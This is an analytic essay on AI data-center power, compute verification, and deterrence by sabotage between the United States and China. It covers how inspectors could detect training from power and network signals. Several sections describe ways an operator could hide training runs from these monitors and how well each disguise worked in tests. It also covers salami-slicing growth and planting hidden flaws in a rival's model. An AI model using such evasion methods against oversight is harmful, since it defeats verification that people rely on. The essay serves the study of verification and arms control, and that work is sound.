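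Developers who do not want to wait for a grid connection install their own generators. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, observes that the projects being built in Texas tend to have their own power and a customer, and cites a plant that the oil company Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection. Such a site still needs an air permit for its turbines, so September's halt applied to it too. November's restart let it go ahead, while projects that depended on ERCOT were still waiting.

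Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site power takes one to two years to obtain and can save a year or more. xAI's Colossus uses about 460 megawatts of gas turbines. On-site power works well for a few hundred megawatts but becomes difficult at several gigawatts, where a single failure is costly and few contractors have experience. Most operators treat it as a temporary source until they get a grid connection. Solar panels with batteries would avoid the wait for turbines, but 2 GW of panels would cover an area the size of Manhattan, and no one is known to plan a gigawatt data center that runs mainly on them. On-site power lets a dash proceed without a utility's consent but makes it depend on a few equipment makers.

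### What each country would have to add

Data centers use a much larger share of the electricity in the United States than in China. The table's figures are each country's share of the AI compute supplied since 2022, multiplied by the world's 30 GW. They are rough because chips differ in how much power they need.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2023 | 4,300 terawatt-hours | 9,500 terawatt-hours |
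| Average output | about 490 GW | about 1,080 GW |
| Share of AI compute supplied since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Power for that share | about 22 GW | about 3 GW |
| Part of average output | about 4% | about 0.3% |

Even if Chinese chips needed four times as much electricity for the same work, they would use only about 1% of the electricity China generates. More power stations would therefore not help a Chinese dash in the near future. Epoch AI says China's shortage of good chips would remain "even with unlimited power capacity". Phillips-Robins and colleagues likewise think China can power every chip it can plausibly produce.

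China's fastest route is to concentrate the chips it has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China gathers two-thirds of its chips into one national project and so has 10% of the world's compute there, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company. That scenario assumed China held 15% of the world total. If its share is 10%, as customs records now suggest, the same effort would yield about 7% of the world's compute. China would also have to link scattered sites or move the chips, since Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

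In the first months of a dash, the United States would need more of nearly everything except chips. If compute grows 2.5-fold in a year and chips become 40% more efficient, the world's data centers need about 1.8 times as much power, or roughly 24 GW more. The American share would be about 18 GW, or fifteen campuses the size of Abilene's. Companies are already building part of this, and a government could speed up the rest. Beyond two or three years, a dash would also depend on fabs, most of which are still in Taiwan.

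China's electricity could matter more in a long race. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that AI chips lose most of their value in about three years, so each country has to keep rebuilding its stock. China's generation has grown more than ten times as fast as America's, it dominates the manufacture of transformers and solar panels, and its state grid company can put new capacity where the data centers are. If Chinese fabs caught up in the 2030s, China could install new chips faster than the United States. Until then, it cannot make the chips it would need to use this advantage.

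### Spare electricity as latent capacity

American utilities build for the hottest afternoons, so they have spare power for most of the year. A Duke University study estimated that the grid could take on about 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their annual electricity use by 0.25% at times of peak demand, or 126 GW if they cut it by 1%. At a little under 2 kilowatts each, 76 GW would run about 40 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI cautions that nobody has tried this at anything near that scale.

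That spare power should count as latent capacity only when a state has chips to use it. Meyer's nuclear index counted electricity supply too, and it credited states that were nowhere near a bomb. A simple rule avoids the same mistake:

usable compute = the smaller of (chips available) and (power available ÷ power needed per chip)

Whichever is scarcer, chips or the power to run them, limits computing capacity, so adding more of the other doesn't increase it. Spare power is part of the United States' option because its companies have more chips coming and could bring home others they hold abroad. For China, spare power matters only if a large supply of chips arrives, from smugglers or its own fabs. Those chips could then be running soon after delivery, which would leave less time to respond.

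Outsiders can see much of the power equipment at AI sites. Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images, permits and company statements. In late 2025 it covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the compute delivered worldwide (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 its public map covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the worldwide total. An intelligence agency should do better, since turbines, substations and cooling equipment are hard to hide. An analyst can use a site's power capacity to estimate how many chips it could hold, even before the chips arrive.

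Spare capacity on the grid is harder to observe, because it is the difference between what power stations could produce and what customers use at a given hour, and promises to cut demand are only written agreements. American regulators publish some of these figures. A rival could learn a good deal from the Texas audit, which requires developers to disclose their power demand, on-site generation, cooling and controlling owners, but ERCOT had not released the findings by late November.

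## Telling commercial use from preparation for a dash

Satellite images and power permits can help a rival estimate how many chips a site could run, but they are little help in predicting whether those chips will be used to serve customers or in a dash to superintelligence. Political scientists use the term distinguishability for how easily an outsider can tell peaceful from threatening uses of the same equipment.

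In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbors less safe, so they arm too and nobody gains. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma almost disappears when weapons for defense differ from weapons for attack, since a state with only fortresses and fixed guns cannot invade anyone. Peaceful states can then recognize one another, get early warning when a neighbor starts buying weapons for an attack, and agree to ban such weapons. Jervis also noted that a rival's new transport route causes more alarm when it has no commercial value, because the only remaining reason to build it is military. Data centers nearly always have commercial value, so building one rarely gives rivals that kind of evidence of military intent.

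### Why states let inspectors into uranium plants

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) apply the idea to equipment with both civilian and military uses. They reviewed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and asked why governments managed to limit some but not others. They judge distinguishability by whether the civilian and military versions look alike, are developed in the same way and are deployed in similar patterns, and by how quickly an owner could convert one into the other.

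They also consider integration, meaning how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors also see things unrelated to their inspection. For example, a team that enters a shipyard to check limits on battleships may also learn about other vessels.

| | Inspection exposes few other secrets | Inspection exposes many other secrets |
|---|---|---|
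| Uses are easy to tell apart | Long-range ballistic missiles: the technology creates few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states agree on limits but rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| Uses are hard to tell apart | Nuclear plants: states accept intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

Nuclear plants score badly on all four tests of distinguishability. An American official wrote in 1967 that governments could often find another country's nuclear plants but usually needed inspections to learn what went on inside. States accepted the inspections because a visitor to an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from its nuclear industry, but it raised no concern about other secrets. It also saw a benefit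 in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Arms control for satellites had the same detection problem and a much worse secrecy problem. A net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for catching satellites, so the superpowers could not verify a ban on such weapons from the ground. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections close enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about American military and civilian spacecraft.

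Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect that any sign of military use will be buried in source code, and that governments will refuse to show their code because AI will be part of so many other weapons and products. That judgment fits drone software better than it fits a large data center. If each chip and the equipment around it draws 1.3 kilowatts, 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, and a site that size needs substations and cooling equipment that are hard to hide.

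The secrets at risk also vary from site to site. Inspectors in an ordinary cloud data center would work near servers holding the data of banks, hospitals and government agencies. The Abilene campus mainly serves OpenAI, so inspectors there would see fewer unrelated secrets but might get close to model weights that cost billions of dollars to produce. Large AI sites therefore seem to fall between nuclear plants and the dead zone. A treaty covering only the biggest ones would have better prospects than a treaty covering AI in general.

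### Signs a rival could look for

No such treaty exists, so for now a worried government has to rely on what it can observe or steal. Six signs might suggest that a country is preparing for a dash, and each also has an ordinary explanation.

| Sign | Who could observe it | An innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller share of compute serves customers | Cloud companies, and customers who face higher prices or tighter limits | A developer is training its next model |
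| Builders link a great many chips into one cluster | Satellite analysts, who see the buildings, and suppliers of network equipment | Commercial developers train on large clusters too |
| Chips sit unused | Chipmakers, customs officials and warehouse staff | The owner is waiting for power, or expects tighter export controls |
| Developers become more secretive | Readers of research papers, and foreign staff who lose access | Companies fear theft of their methods |
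| Staff move from products to research | Recruiters, former employees and informants | Better models will sell better |
| The government directs the work | Readers of budgets and contracts, or spies if the orders are secret | Industrial policy, or ordinary military uses of AI |

A dash might barely change the share of compute serving customers, though that share seems the most direct test. Even a million H100s would be only about 7% of the compute that the five largest American owners held at the end of 2025. Chip sales are also growing so fast that a government could use the newest chips for a dash and leave customers with the ones they had. Customers would see slower growth in supply, which they might attribute to limited production at TSMC. Cloud companies suddenly dropping thousands of customers, many of them abroad, would be a much clearer warning.

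Large linked clusters are good evidence of training, because serving customers usually needs only small groups of closely linked chips. However, every leading developer trains on large clusters, so they are weak evidence of preparation for a dash.

Unused chips look more suspicious than chips in use, since they lose value too quickly for a company to store them for long. But the company may only be waiting for electrical transformers. Arnold's example of a Chinese stockpile meant for cloud computing is ambiguous in the same way. Stored chips also draw no electricity, so a rival monitoring power use will miss them.

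Secrecy is even harder to interpret. While Anthropic was using its Mythos model only internally, an outsider could not have known whether it was testing the model or keeping an advantage to itself. Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence by sabotage requires developers to protect their models well enough to keep them from terrorists, but not so well that rival governments can no longer monitor the work. A company that improves its security for good reasons therefore makes rival governments more anxious. The same problem affects where companies build data centers and how strongly they protect them.

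Staff movements could be an important sign of preparation for a dash while a few hundred people hold the key skills. But if AI systems took over the research, a project would need fewer people, so staff movements would become a less useful sign as the danger grew.

Government direction of computing is the hardest sign to explain commercially, especially if officials order cloud companies to give up paying customers. The government could still have a narrower purpose, such as cyber defense, and outsiders might never learn of a secret order. Chip counts cannot show whether a government that gives such orders wants to keep a dash available.

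### How much a sign should change a rival's mind

A sign's value as evidence depends on how much more often it appears in preparations for a dash than in commercial build-ups. To take an invented example, suppose an intelligence agency initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a build-up is preparation for a dash. Out of 2,000 similar build-ups, it would expect 100 to be preparation for a dash and 1,900 to be commercial.

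Suppose also that 90% of dashes involve a very large cluster, and so do 60% of commercial build-ups. The agency would find such clusters in 90 dashes and 1,140 commercial projects. When it sees one, the chance that it is looking at a dash is 90 ÷ 1,230, or about 7%, only slightly higher than the 5% chance before it saw the cluster.

Now take an order that forces cloud companies to drop paying customers, and suppose it accompanies 60% of dashes and 3% of commercial build-ups. The agency would expect it in 60 dashes and 57 commercial projects, so its suspicion would rise to 60 ÷ 117, or about 51%. In general:

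new odds = old odds × (share of dashes with the sign ÷ share of commercial build-ups with the sign)

The old odds are 1 to 19. The large cluster multiplies them by 1.5, and the order multiplies them by 20. The agency can use the same method to decide what to conclude when it looks carefully and finds nothing.

| Sign | Suspicion if present | Suspicion if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Very large cluster (90% of dashes, 60% of commercial build-ups) | 7% | 1.3% |
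| Order to drop customers (60% of dashes, 3% of commercial build-ups) | 51% | 2.1% |

A large cluster is poor evidence that a country is preparing for a dash, but the lack of one is fairly good evidence that it isn't, because few dashes would go ahead without one. A government that wants to reassure a rival could therefore give up something that almost any dash would need.

Several weak signs add up only if they are independent. Three independent signs, each as weak as the large cluster, would raise the probability that a dash is being prepared from 5% to 15%. But a large cluster, its power contract and its cooling plant all follow from one decision to build, so an analyst who counts them separately will be overconfident.

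An agency's conclusion also depends on its initial suspicion. The order to drop customers would raise its estimated probability of preparation for a dash from 1% to 17%, or from 20% to 83%. Two honest analysts could therefore disagree about whether the same order justifies waking the president. Levite found that intelligence estimates often credited states with nuclear ambitions they did not have, which suggests that starting with too much suspicion is the more common mistake.

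A government planning a dash can also learn the signs and avoid them. If only 10% of dashes involved an order to drop customers, seeing such an order would raise the estimated probability of a dash to just 15%, and not seeing one would leave it at almost 5%.

Even if a state thinks a project is 51% likely to be preparation for a dash, sabotage is a bad idea because it would hit a commercial project about half the time. Spending more on intelligence or asking for an explanation makes sense at that confidence, since a mistake would do little harm.

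### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could get much stronger evidence than spies if governments let them in. The simplest inspection is to count the chips, which needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes teams that visit a declared data center, read each chip's unique identifier and confirm that none is missing. The teams could then compare the electricity the chips should draw with what the site uses. If a site declares 100,000 H100s and draws 150 megawatts instead of 130, the extra 20 could power about 15,000 undeclared chips, or inefficient cooling could explain it.

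Inspectors would also need to audit the buildings. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors check a nuclear plant against the design information its owner supplied. In a data center, such a check could reveal an undeclared room or network connection. Security is harder to audit. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could confirm fairly easily that a site protects its chips from theft, but less easily that it meets the much higher standard needed to protect model weights.

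Both methods require inspectors to know where to go. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The range for larger sites is probably too low, since the data lack many corporate and Chinese facilities. Outsiders cannot distinguish a small site's power signature from that of a hospital, a cold-storage warehouse or a supermarket with a lot of refrigeration. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a 10-megawatt site could run about 7,700 H100s, so a state could spread 100,000 across 13 such sites.

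Baker and colleagues recommend combining satellite images with records from the suppliers of specialized data-center equipment. They add that whistleblowers and records of each chip's movements could expose a project even if it used many small clusters.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. Several teams published tests of workload checks in 2026, with encouraging but early results. In a training step, the chips run the model forward to make predictions, work backward to find how each number in the model should change, and then update the numbers. Serving a customer uses only the forward part. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded five seconds at a time. Using 930 recordings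 of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, their software told training, serving and non-AI computing apart with 97% accuracy.

The chip's own sensors can do something similar, but the operator controls the software that reads them and could replay old data. A probe that belongs to the inspectors avoids this problem but requires physical access and probably a permanent presence on site. The tests used one chip and models of at most 21 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers the related task of checking a chip's work against what its operator declared, and also relies on measurements from a single H200.

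A power meter for the whole building would be less intrusive. In synchronous training, all the chips finish one step before any starts the next, so about once a second power rises while they calculate and falls while they exchange results. This rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore adapts a method that sonar operators use to follow a tone whose pitch drifts. The method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings and raised a false alarm in 1% of recordings without training. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

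All of those recordings came from a simulation, and other equipment with a similar rhythm also set off the alarm. False alarms would be common in a worldwide system. Kimpson and colleagues set a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for a full day's observation. With one meter at each of the 335 to 1,325 larger data centers, that rate would produce between one false alarm every three days and slightly more than one a day, and inspectors would have to investigate each.

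*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data center and the outside world. Inspectors would store a hash (a short code computed from the data) and a timestamp for everything that passed through. If they later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the stored hashes. This could show whether the operator declared its work honestly, but not which kinds of work an agreement should allow or whether the declared work complies.

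An inspector could also be an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues count transparency into data centers among the measures that would help keep deterrence by sabotage stable, and an AI inspector could provide it while preserving confidentiality. The inspector would run inside the data center and read code, logs and the instructions that researchers gave their AI systems. It would tell the rival government only whether the work complied.

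Nuclear scientists have tried the same approach with warheads. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments that could measure plutonium behind a barrier and show inspectors only a red or a green light. The governments never put the system into use. An AI inspector would be harder to trust, because both governments would have to accept the model, the chips it ran on and the completeness of the logs. AI inspection is the least ready of these methods, but it could come closest to determining a project's purpose.

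The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would combine several of these checks and make the chips easier to judge. Training a large model requires huge flows of data between chips, while serving one needs fast connections only within small groups. The treaty would allow limits on the connections, so a cluster could serve customers but would train slowly. An owner would have to rebuild the network before a dash, which would take time and might be visible. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this slows the conversion from peaceful to threatening use. Where inspectors still could not rule out forbidden work, the treaty would require the owner to switch the chips off. Continuous monitoring would be expensive, and in Gan's model its cost strongly affects how long a pause can last.

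### Training that looks like customer service

An operator who has promised only to serve customers could hide training among the serving. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which included slowing the chips and mixing training steps with decoy requests. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a detector that had been trained only on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth trained only a small part added to a model, in short bursts between decoy requests, and the detector caught it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the brief dip in power when the model updates raised that to 98% or more.

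For a whole building, Kimpson and colleagues found that only one of eight disguises worked: varying the amount of work in each step wildly. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but at least 87% of such runs were still caught within a day. It also made models learn less efficiently, so the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result in small experiments. If very large runs needed the same extra compute, a 10^28 FLOP run on a million H100s would take 21 to 40 months instead of eleven. Even if the disguise worked, it would therefore give a rival more time to respond.

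These results address the worry about one enormous hidden training run well, but they are less helpful against a state that already has strong models. A small amount of extra training might be enough to produce a dangerous capability, as Barnett and Scher warned, and small changes to an existing model were the hardest to detect. A project that ran thousands of automated researchers would not need to disguise anything, because power readings would not distinguish an AI system designing experiments from one answering customers. Limits on connections between chips would not stop it either, since each copy needs only a small group of chips.

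A site's network traffic might reveal more. A data center that serves millions of people exchanges data with them all day, while a fleet of automated researchers would exchange data mostly within the site. A site that used a gigawatt and sent out very little data would therefore need explaining. There might be a legitimate explanation, since companies already run many AI agents to write their own software. A dishonest operator could also generate false traffic.

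### Growth that crosses no line

A country could also approach a dash so gradually that no single step stood out, which Delaney calls salami-slicing. This works because each step is only weak evidence of a dash. Suppose a rival observes a month of growth that would occur in 95% of dashes and 90% of commercial build-ups. If the rival had put the chance of a dash at 5%, that month would raise it to 5.3%. Twelve such months would raise it to about 9%, even if each counted as independent evidence. If the country's compute kept pace with recent chip sales, it would have grown about 2.5-fold in that year. The rival would have learned very little about the country's intentions and would have less time to respond.

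Delaney replies that a state can communicate where its limit lies by taking small actions first. China might begin with a minor cyberattack and wait for Washington to react, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened. This approach works only if the victim understands the message, and if secret sabotage makes a training run fail, its owners may blame their own software.

The limit on uranium enrichment is a better reply, because enrichment is gradual too. Nothing special happens to uranium at 3.67%, but the negotiators of the 2015 deal chose that figure, and from then on anyone could see when Iran had passed it. During the disarmament talks between the world wars, some delegates argued that no one could separate offensive from defensive weapons. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that practical people could recognize cases well to either side of the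 boundary even if it was inexact. Governments could likewise agree on a maximum size for training runs or clusters, even though any number would be somewhat arbitrary.

An AI limit would need revision much more often than the uranium limit. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, then two years after the governments signed, developers under an unchanged limit could do what had originally required eight times as much compute. A company that had built just below the limit would have to cut back each time the governments lowered it, and it would probably lobby against every change.

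### Companies that say they want superintelligence

A commercial project can also be preparation for a dash. Barnett and Scher observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build AI that exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues write that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way, with money from some of the world's most powerful corporations. Even a rival certain that a project was commercial would therefore have reason to fear it.

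The evidence is also weaker when companies openly aim to build superintelligence, because they behave much as a government in a dash would. Suppose commercial developers began cutting off customers to free chips for research, so that this sign appeared in 30% of commercial build-ups instead of 3%. Seeing it would then raise the estimated probability of a dash from 5% to less than 10%.

A rival government could watch whether a country's best models still reach customers. Commercial developers have to sell what they make, and releasing their best models lets rivals study and copy them, whereas other governments most fear one country having sole access to superhuman AI. This test is slow because developers release models some time after finishing them, and the delay could matter most during rapid progress, when a few months might be decisive.

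Governments could also restrict an activity regardless of the motive behind it. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states might do better to restrict behavior than equipment. They concede that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done, which would work poorly for superintelligence. But governments could restrict a behavior that comes earlier, such as Hendrycks and Khoja's threshold of a huge fleet of AIs developing the next generation with full autonomy. A rule against that would apply equally to companies and ministries.

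A ban on autonomous research would spare inspectors from judging intentions, and I think it is the most promising way to deal with companies that seek superintelligence for profit. But enforcing it would depend on the least developed verification methods, since a power meter cannot distinguish autonomous research from ordinary customer service. For the next few years, inspectors could probably verify limits on chips or large training runs much more reliably.

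## Location and protection of data centers as signals

Even without inspectors, a rival can see from orbit where a large data center stands, and can often learn roughly how well it is protected. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use both location and protection to keep deterrence stable. They advise building the largest AI data centers far from cities and formally agreeing not to fortify them. If two rival powers did so, each could disable the other's biggest AI projects without killing many people, and each would know that the other could do the same.

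### Where the advice comes from

During the Cold War, the superpowers put missile silos and command posts away from large cities. Hendrycks and colleagues call this city avoidance. A strike on a remote data center would kill fewer people than a strike on one in a suburb, so the targeted government would be under less pressure to retaliate.

The advice against fortification follows the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against each other's missiles. The limits left most people in both countries exposed, which preserved mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that even a rumor of a fortified superintelligence project would frighten a rival.

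MAIM combines two Cold War precedents awkwardly, since data centers would be remote like missile silos but vulnerable like cities. The superpowers encased their silos in concrete, because a first strike was pointless if the missiles could survive it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even let each side defend one silo field. MAIM's combination is logically consistent, but the Cold War offers few examples of governments agreeing to leave a prized strategic project open to attack.

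Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that fortification would work. They argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and that building underground can take three to five times as long. A gigawatt site usually takes two to three years to build, so their estimate, for which they cite no source, implies 6 to 15 years underground. They expect the total cost to reach several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would also struggle to cool the chips and to enlarge the site later, and saboteurs would have years to interfere with construction.

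A country in a race could hardly accept that delay. Even the fastest such project would open four years later than an ordinary one. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would grow about fortyfold in that time.

### Remote sites suit almost everyone

Companies are already putting new data centers in rural areas for their own reasons. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026) reports that 67% of planned American data centers are in rural areas, compared with 13% of those already operating. These figures use census categories and a database from February 2026. The planned group includes sites under construction and land that developers are holding for later.

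The main attraction is cheaper energy, according to *Data Center Warfare*, a Modern War Institute article by two scholars at the US Naval War College. The article describes a proposed 40,000-acre campus in rural Utah, nearly three times the area of Manhattan, with a 9 GW gas power station and its own pipeline. At a little under 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 9 GW would run nearly 5 million of them, about 30% of the number running worldwide at the end of 2025. Going by the Texas audit, many such proposals will never be built.

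The Utah campus would fit the MAIM advice closely. An attacker could stop it by cutting the gas pipeline, probably without cutting power to any town. But a campus with few neighbors and its own power would also suit a government planning a rapid push to superintelligence, and a company that only wanted cheap gas would choose the same place.

China's western data centers are just as hard to interpret. In 2022 the Chinese government launched East Data, West Computing, a plan that directs construction to eight regional hubs. Four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and power cost less than on the coast. An American analyst might notice that the plan also moves computing away from the Pacific, where the US Navy operates. Chinese officials can point to the savings and the jobs the plan brings to poorer regions.

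Harris and Harris (2025) would look for land in the same places as Hendrycks and colleagues, although they want a site that can withstand a rival's attack rather than one that a rival can destroy. For *America’s Superintelligence Project*, the two brothers, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists about how the United States could run a national superintelligence project and protect it from China. They recommend new sites in "Middle America", far from cities. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they want to limit casualties, since they expect the site to attract sabotage and perhaps missiles. They also want distance to keep spies out, and they worry that town records and freedom-of-information requests could reveal secrets.

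Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily spot a compound in the desert, while Harris and Harris think a remote site is harder to observe. Both are probably right, since satellites can see the buildings but a foreign agent would stand out in a small town. Harris and Harris would also exempt the site from regulations to speed up its power supply, which could remove some of the permits that outside analysts use to estimate a site's capacity.

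A data center in a city is no more reassuring to rivals than one elsewhere. xAI finished its first Colossus data center quickly partly because it moved into a disused appliance factory in Memphis. A government in a hurry might also choose an existing building in a city, where nearby civilians would make a rival more reluctant to attack.

### Whether remoteness invites an attack

Remote sites reduce the harm an attack does to the attacker as well as to the victim. Suppose China values stopping a real American dash at 100 units, gains nothing from hitting a commercial project, and would lose 50 units from any strike through retaliation and the risk of war. It would gain from striking only if it thought the chance of a dash was above 50 ÷ 100, or 50%. If moving the data center to a desert reduced that loss to 20 units, the threshold would fall to 20%. An attacker that struck at exactly that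 level of suspicion would hit a commercial project four times out of five.

Remote siting also makes the threat of attack more believable, which could discourage governments from attempting a dash. Whether this outweighs the added risk of mistaken attacks depends on how good the attacker's information is. If inspections kept suspicion of honest projects near 5%, an attack threshold of 20% would do them little harm. With poor information, remote siting could encourage mistaken attacks more than it prevents a dash. The case for remote siting therefore depends on the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend.

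A data center far from cities may still be near nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute also lists a plan for a 7.2 GW campus in Montana, which has about 150 of the country's 450 silos for long-range missiles. A missile aimed at a data center there could look like the start of a nuclear war. Delaney points out that China apparently cannot launch a long-range missile strike that Washington would know to be non-nuclear. China has a similar overlap in Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where researchers using satellite images found new silo fields in 2021, although both regions are vast.

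In his version of the siting advice, Delaney suggests keeping data centers away from critical military infrastructure as well as civilian infrastructure.

### What protection is for

Owners protect data centers against thieves, fires, storms, terrorists and foreign governments, and many measures work against several of these threats. Demand for protection has grown since Iranian strikes hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf in 2026. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller 2026) describes new interest in underground sites, which had been an expensive niche. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* reports that fear of war and natural disasters is behind much of the demand. These customers mostly want to store data safely, and Semafor notes that the largest data centers would be difficult to put underground.

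Much useful protection is cheap. Harris and Harris toured a large AI data center worth about $2 billion with former special forces operators, who saw a way to disable it for $20,000 to $30,000. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris put the cost of preventing the attack at a few hundred thousand dollars, or about 0.01% to 0.05% of the site's value. A careful owner would pay for such a fix, and a rival would have little reason to find it alarming.

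Security Level 5, defined in a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, is far more demanding. It is meant to stop the best intelligence services from stealing a model they have made a top priority, and it requires a completely isolated network and close checks on hardware. Harris and Harris conclude from their interviews that owners almost certainly could not upgrade existing sites to this standard and would have to build new ones. A new, isolated and heavily guarded site would look very much like preparation for a dash to superintelligence, even if its owner only wanted to stop theft.

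Harris and Harris argue that a country racing to build superintelligence cannot protect a model from theft without also protecting its data center from destruction. If sabotage destroyed a secure data center, the project would have to stop and fall behind, or move to a less secure one where spies could steal the model. They credit Hendrycks with noticing that this does not apply if two countries only want to keep each other from superintelligence. Losing a data center then need not expose the model, because the owner can store a copy safely and has no need to resume work at once.

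Fortifying a data center is a sensible precaution in a race to superintelligence but largely unnecessary in a working regime of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A rival that sees the fortification can infer that the owner doubts the regime will hold, though the owner could have those doubts without planning a dash to superintelligence.

The rest of Harris and Harris's plan would probably worry Beijing more than the buildings. They argue that no facility is impenetrable, so the project would need offensive operations against Chinese AI efforts from the start, to slow China down.

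### Delaney's two policy packages

The right level of protection depends on which outcome a government wants. Delaney describes one set of policies for people who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race for superintelligence, and another for people who prefer the race.

| | If one prefers mutual sabotage | If one prefers an American race |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Remote, and separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure | Hardened in advance, with investment in training spread over several sites |
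| Security | No pursuit of Security Level 5, so that rivals can see more and cyberattacks work better | Protection strong enough for work to continue under attack |
| Message to China | Superintelligence is dangerous for everyone | The United States does not plan to crush China |
| Plans for a crisis | Prepared options for halting a rival's AI development | A credible promise of severe retaliation for sabotage |

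Delaney does not choose between them. He thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to learn to control superintelligence in time, and how much it matters if China shares control of the future. Someone who thinks controlling superintelligence is nearly impossible without a long pause would accept more risk of conflict to get one.

Under the racing package, the United States would try to convince China of its good intentions while hardening the sites that China would want to be able to stop. Its promises would be less convincing because it would also be removing China's means of enforcing them. The sabotage package has a problem that Barnett and Scher identified, which is that security loose enough for a rival to monitor a project may not keep out thieves.

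Hardening data centers might not work. Delaney notes that AI compute is currently concentrated in a few places, and that hardening them would take time, during which China could catch up. China could also make the American government afraid to use a model by planting hidden flaws in it, or merely by claiming to have done so. In the extreme case, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could damage electronics and the power grid over a large part of the country.

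Leaving data centers exposed might also give a rival less of an advantage than it hopes for. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* uses a quantitative model to estimate that even extensive attacks on compute would delay a country by roughly one to five years. A government could offset much of the damage by taking control of the surviving chips. A country that left its data centers exposed would risk a serious delay of a few years, but not the permanent loss of its chance to build superintelligence.

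### Iran's plant at Fordow

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a rival hardened its project against attack, refused transparency and negotiation, and ignored milder sabotage, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, is a precedent for treating protection as evidence of intent.

President Obama revealed an Iranian enrichment plant on September 25, 2009, alongside the leaders of France and Britain. He said that Iran had been building it covertly for several years (White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009). The plant was on a military base (Arms Control Association, *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*). An official told reporters that it was underground and would hold 3,000 centrifuges (MPR News, *US, UK, French heads demand Iran nuke site opened*,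 2009). By then Iran had set up more than 8,000 centrifuges elsewhere.

Obama called Fordow's "size and configuration" inconsistent with a peaceful program, and calculations of its capacity support that judgment. At 0.9 SWU a year each, 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges would do 2,700 SWU a year. Enriching a year's fuel for a large power reactor takes roughly 100,000 SWU, so Fordow would have needed nearly 40 years to do it. Starting with reactor-grade uranium, it could have done the 1,920 SWU needed for a bomb in under nine months.

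Iran had broken its duty to tell inspectors about the plant early, and declared it only that week. It said it wanted a fallback in case someone bombed its main plant. The attacks of June 2025 showed that this fear was reasonable, but the fear does not explain why the fallback was the wrong size to fuel power stations.

In 2012 Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which it would have moved enough enrichment into the mountain at Fordow that an Israeli attack could no longer stop its nuclear program. Similarly, if a country fortified a data center, a rival could no longer respond effectively once the defenses were finished, whatever the owner intended. The rival would then have a reason to attack before they were finished.

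### How much of the inference carries over

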